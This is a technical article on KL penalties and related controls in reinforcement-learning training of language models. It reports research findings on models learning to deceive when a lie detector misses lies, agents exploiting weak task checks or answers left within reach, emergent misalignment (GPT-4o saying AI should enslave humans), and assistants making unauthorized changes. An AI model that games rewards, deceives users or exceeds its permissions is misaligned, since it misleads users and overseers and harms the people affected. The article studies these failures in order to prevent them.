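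Developers can also change what the model learns from each reply without changing the reward or the distance. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at ICML 2026, does this by swapping prompts. The model first writes replies to prompts that discourage some misbehavior, such as "be honest to the user". Training then reinforces the high-scoring replies as if they had answered prompts that permit or request that misbehavior. This teaches the model to behave well even when its instructions allow it not to, and any misbehavior that is still reinforced is learned as following instructions rather than as a general habit.

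The researchers compared recontextualization with a KL penalty in an experiment on deceptive emails. They based the reward on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies, so that lies it missed scored higher than honest replies. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 49 percentage points. A strong enough KL penalty prevented most of the increase but also limited the reward. Writing replies under an honest prompt and training on them under a neutral one, a version of recontextualization, reduced deception by 1.7 points. All the versions they tested earned more true reward than training with a stronger KL penalty.

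This is to be expected when the designers have some idea of what might go wrong. The KL penalty discourages every departure, useful or not, while changing the prompt, or recontextualization, targets one kind. The idea can be vague. In a related experiment, a prompt about overfitting to the evaluation worked better than one that described the specific cheat. But recontextualization trains the model on replies that do not match their instructions, and the researchers saw some decline in instruction following. When they used a better lie detector, which caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception to 4.4% and recontextualization only to 6.0%.

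### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

Developers of reasoning models often use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. Lambert argues that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. If the reward is reliable, the penalty mostly hinders training. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the judge on GSM8K with a rule-based check, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with one.

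*GLM-5* (2026), the report on Zhipu AI's model, says the penalty was removed from the reasoning stage for speed. *Kimi K3* (2026), on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is another recipe that Lambert lists as having no penalty. Accounts of its predecessor, Kimi K2, conflict, since Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that kept the penalty. The practice has not disappeared, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a corrected way to estimate the penalty.

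In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use a computer's command line. Lambert, one of the researchers, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe removed the penalty by setting its coefficient, β, to zero. The team's 9-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4% to 65.6% on one set of terminal tasks.

Removing the penalty can also end useful exploration too soon. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small model to turn questions into database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of its choices, a measure of how varied they are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. Training went better when the penalty kept the model exploring early on and was then phased out, with the penalty weight β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that.

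Program-checked rewards also have loopholes. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review 14,601 of their automatically generated tasks. It flagged 76% for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11% for leaving the answer where the agent could find it. After the same model repaired most of the tasks, training on them gave the 65.6% above, compared with 59.8% for the original set. This approach fixes the reward instead of constraining the policy, which also avoids the risk that a penalty preserves wrong answers a checker accepts.

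### Controlling drift from the sampler

Training recipes without a reference policy still limit how far the model moves, but they measure from a different starting point. Large training systems use one program to generate replies and another to update the model. The two often run at the same time for speed, so a reply may come from a version of the model several updates old. Even with identical parameters, small numerical differences can make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token, and updates based on the wrong probabilities can ruin a training run.

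*GLM-5* compares the two programs' probabilities for each token and ignores the token if one is more than twice the other. Ivison and colleagues instead skip updates for tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. A rare token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.03% would fail the first test because its probability has tripled, but pass the second because the difference is only 0.0002. *DeepSeek-V3.2* discards whole unsuccessful replies if the current policy has moved too far from the one that wrote them.

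Such controls are needed in practice because training can become unstable. In the *GLM-5* runs, a component that selected slightly different parts of the text each time made performance drop drastically within a few steps. Ivison and colleagues often saw training collapse after 300 steps, and found that a less noisy system for running the agents' commands could be enough to reach 1,000 steps smoothly. Lambert adds that the instabilities grew when an agent took more than ten turns and were absent below five.

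The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) was trained from scratch, so it had no earlier model to serve as a fixed reference. Its KL penalty instead discouraged divergence from the policy that had just generated the data. When the researchers removed this penalty and rewards were sparse, errors increased during training rather than falling.

Like PPO's clipping, these controls do not limit total drift. Lambert shows an unpenalized run of about a million episodes in which the KL divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. Training was stable, but nothing in the objective prevented the divergence from rising further.

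### When the penalty is not the one intended

Where developers do keep a KL penalty, the code may not apply the one they wrote down. Training has to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Let w be a sampled token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the new policy. Three common estimators are

K1 = −ln w

K2 = ½ (ln w)²

K3 = w − 1 − ln w

K1 and K3 both average to the correct KL divergence. Developers often prefer K3 because it is less noisy and never negative. But training depends on the gradient of the estimate, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. If the estimate goes directly into the loss, it pushes down the log-probability of each sampled token with the following strength:

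| Estimator | Push on a sampled token | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 1 | None |
| K2 | −ln w | Reduces KL(new ‖ reference), as intended |
| K3 | 1 − w | Reduces KL(reference ‖ new) |

When K1 is added to the loss, each token gets the same push every time the policy picks it. Because probabilities must add up to one, these pushes cancel on average and the penalty has no effect. K1 works properly when it is subtracted from the reward instead, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that K3 gives a biased gradient in either place. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a fix in one open-source library, which reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of K2.

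K3 and the intended penalty nearly agree for small departures, but they differ greatly when a rare token becomes common. Suppose the reference policy picks a token once in a million times and the new policy picks it 10% of the time. The push from the intended penalty is ln 100,000, or about 11.5. The push from K3 is just under 1, and it would still be just under 1 if the reference policy picked the token a thousand times less often.

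The eventual policy can be very different. If that token earns 5β more reward than any alternative, the optimal policy under the intended penalty picks it about 0.015% of the time. Following the K3 gradient instead leads to a policy that picks it 80% of the time, provided training samples it often enough to reinforce it. A developer who relies on the penalty to keep rare actions rare would get very little protection.

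K3 errs in the other direction, pushing back too strongly, when the policy makes a token much less likely. If a token's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, the intended penalty pushes it back up with a strength of 4.6 each time the policy samples it, while K3 pushes with a strength of 99. *DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies this as the case where the original K3 estimator errs most.

Using replies from an older version of the policy adds another error, because the averages are then over the older policy's choices instead of the current one's. *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that every configuration it studied is biased in that case. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects K3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies K3 by a factor that equals one but whose gradient supplies the missing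 term. Correcting for the probability of a whole long reply is possible in principle but very noisy.

For penalties on divergence from the sampler, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates the divergence by drawing extra tokens at each position. Individual estimates can be negative without being wrong, and setting them to zero would bias the result.

### Forgetting other skills

Developers also use the KL penalty to protect abilities that the reward does not measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when β is zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model, so nothing in it discourages catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during training on a new task.

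In practice, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than this suggests. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which Lambert summarizes, compared it with supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's other abilities, and the trained model ended closer to the original without any penalty for departing from it. Many policies can solve a new task, and a model that learns from its own replies tends to find one near where it started. The researchers traced the whole difference to training on the model's own replies. Penalizing bad replies as well as reinforcing good ones made no discernible difference.

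They could also predict forgetting from the KL divergence alone, measured as KL(original ‖ new) on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. A developer can compute the divergence without knowing which old skills are at risk. It increases much more than the usual penalty does when the new model loses behavior the original had. The faulty K3 gradient also reduces this divergence, so it may protect old skills better than the penalty it was meant to implement.

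Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model heavily for failing to cover its target, but this does not make it forget less than reinforcement learning. The target is the new dataset, and covering it does not preserve skills the dataset leaves out. Lambert cites an experiment in which models learned to navigate streets with directions such as "north" and then had to follow "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the second task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

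Models that tend to stay close to the reference policy can still drift from it, especially over several stages of training. *GLM-5* reports that optimizing for one goal after another can gradually degrade earlier abilities. Its last stage therefore trains the model to match the final checkpoints of the earlier stages, using prompts from each. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar method, in which separate experts learn mathematics, coding and other fields, and a single model then learns to minimize its KL divergence from them. Both methods bring back KL divergence after reinforcement learning, but as the goal of training instead of a limit on it, and they measure it from highly trained models rather than the original one.

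Training without a penalty can also improve skills outside the task. The score of the terminal agent that Ivison and colleagues trained rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on a test of fixing software bugs, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics, where the agent had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. But these tests all measure problem-solving, so they would not show whether the agent had become less honest or more willing to carry out a harmful request.

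### When bad behavior spreads

Narrow training can change a model's behavior in areas that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. The model then gave malicious answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including answers saying that AI should enslave humans.

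*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a KL penalty toward the original, safe model as one of several protections a company could add when customers fine-tune its models. The penalty limited the spread of misalignment, but it also interfered with learning some harmless tasks. Mixing ordinary instruction data into the training set worked better overall, if the researchers chose examples to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did.

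The trade-off arises partly because a penalty on the customer's own prompts limits how well the model learns the task as well as the side effects. A penalty on other prompts can limit the side effects while interfering less with the task. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Fine-tuning only on bad medical advice made models generally misaligned. Adding a KL penalty on text from other fields limited the misalignment to medical advice. The generally misaligned models fit the training data better and were more robust to small changes in their parameters, which helps explain why training tends to produce them unless something prevents it.

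This is good evidence that a KL penalty can confine a change in behavior to the prompts where developers want it. But this depends on the penalty's dataset covering the right prompts. A model could match the original on every prompt in the dataset and still behave differently in a situation unlike any of them.

### Preserving a model and preserving the world

In all these tests of forgetting and misalignment, success means that the new model answers as the old one would have. That is a reasonable goal for a developer who has already tested the old model, but it is not a limit on impact. A model that loses its Portuguese while learning to answer questions at an English-only help desk has changed a great deal, perhaps without any effect on the world around it. A small change in the model can also do great damage, as in the earlier case of the deleted project folder. Penalties on the states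 an agent visits directly target changes in the world rather than in the model, though only for the states their designers chose to measure.

Effects can also grow while the policy stays the same. If an assistant makes an unauthorized change in one of every ten office tasks, expanding it from a thousand accounts to a million multiplies the number of such changes by a thousand, even though the KL divergence is zero.
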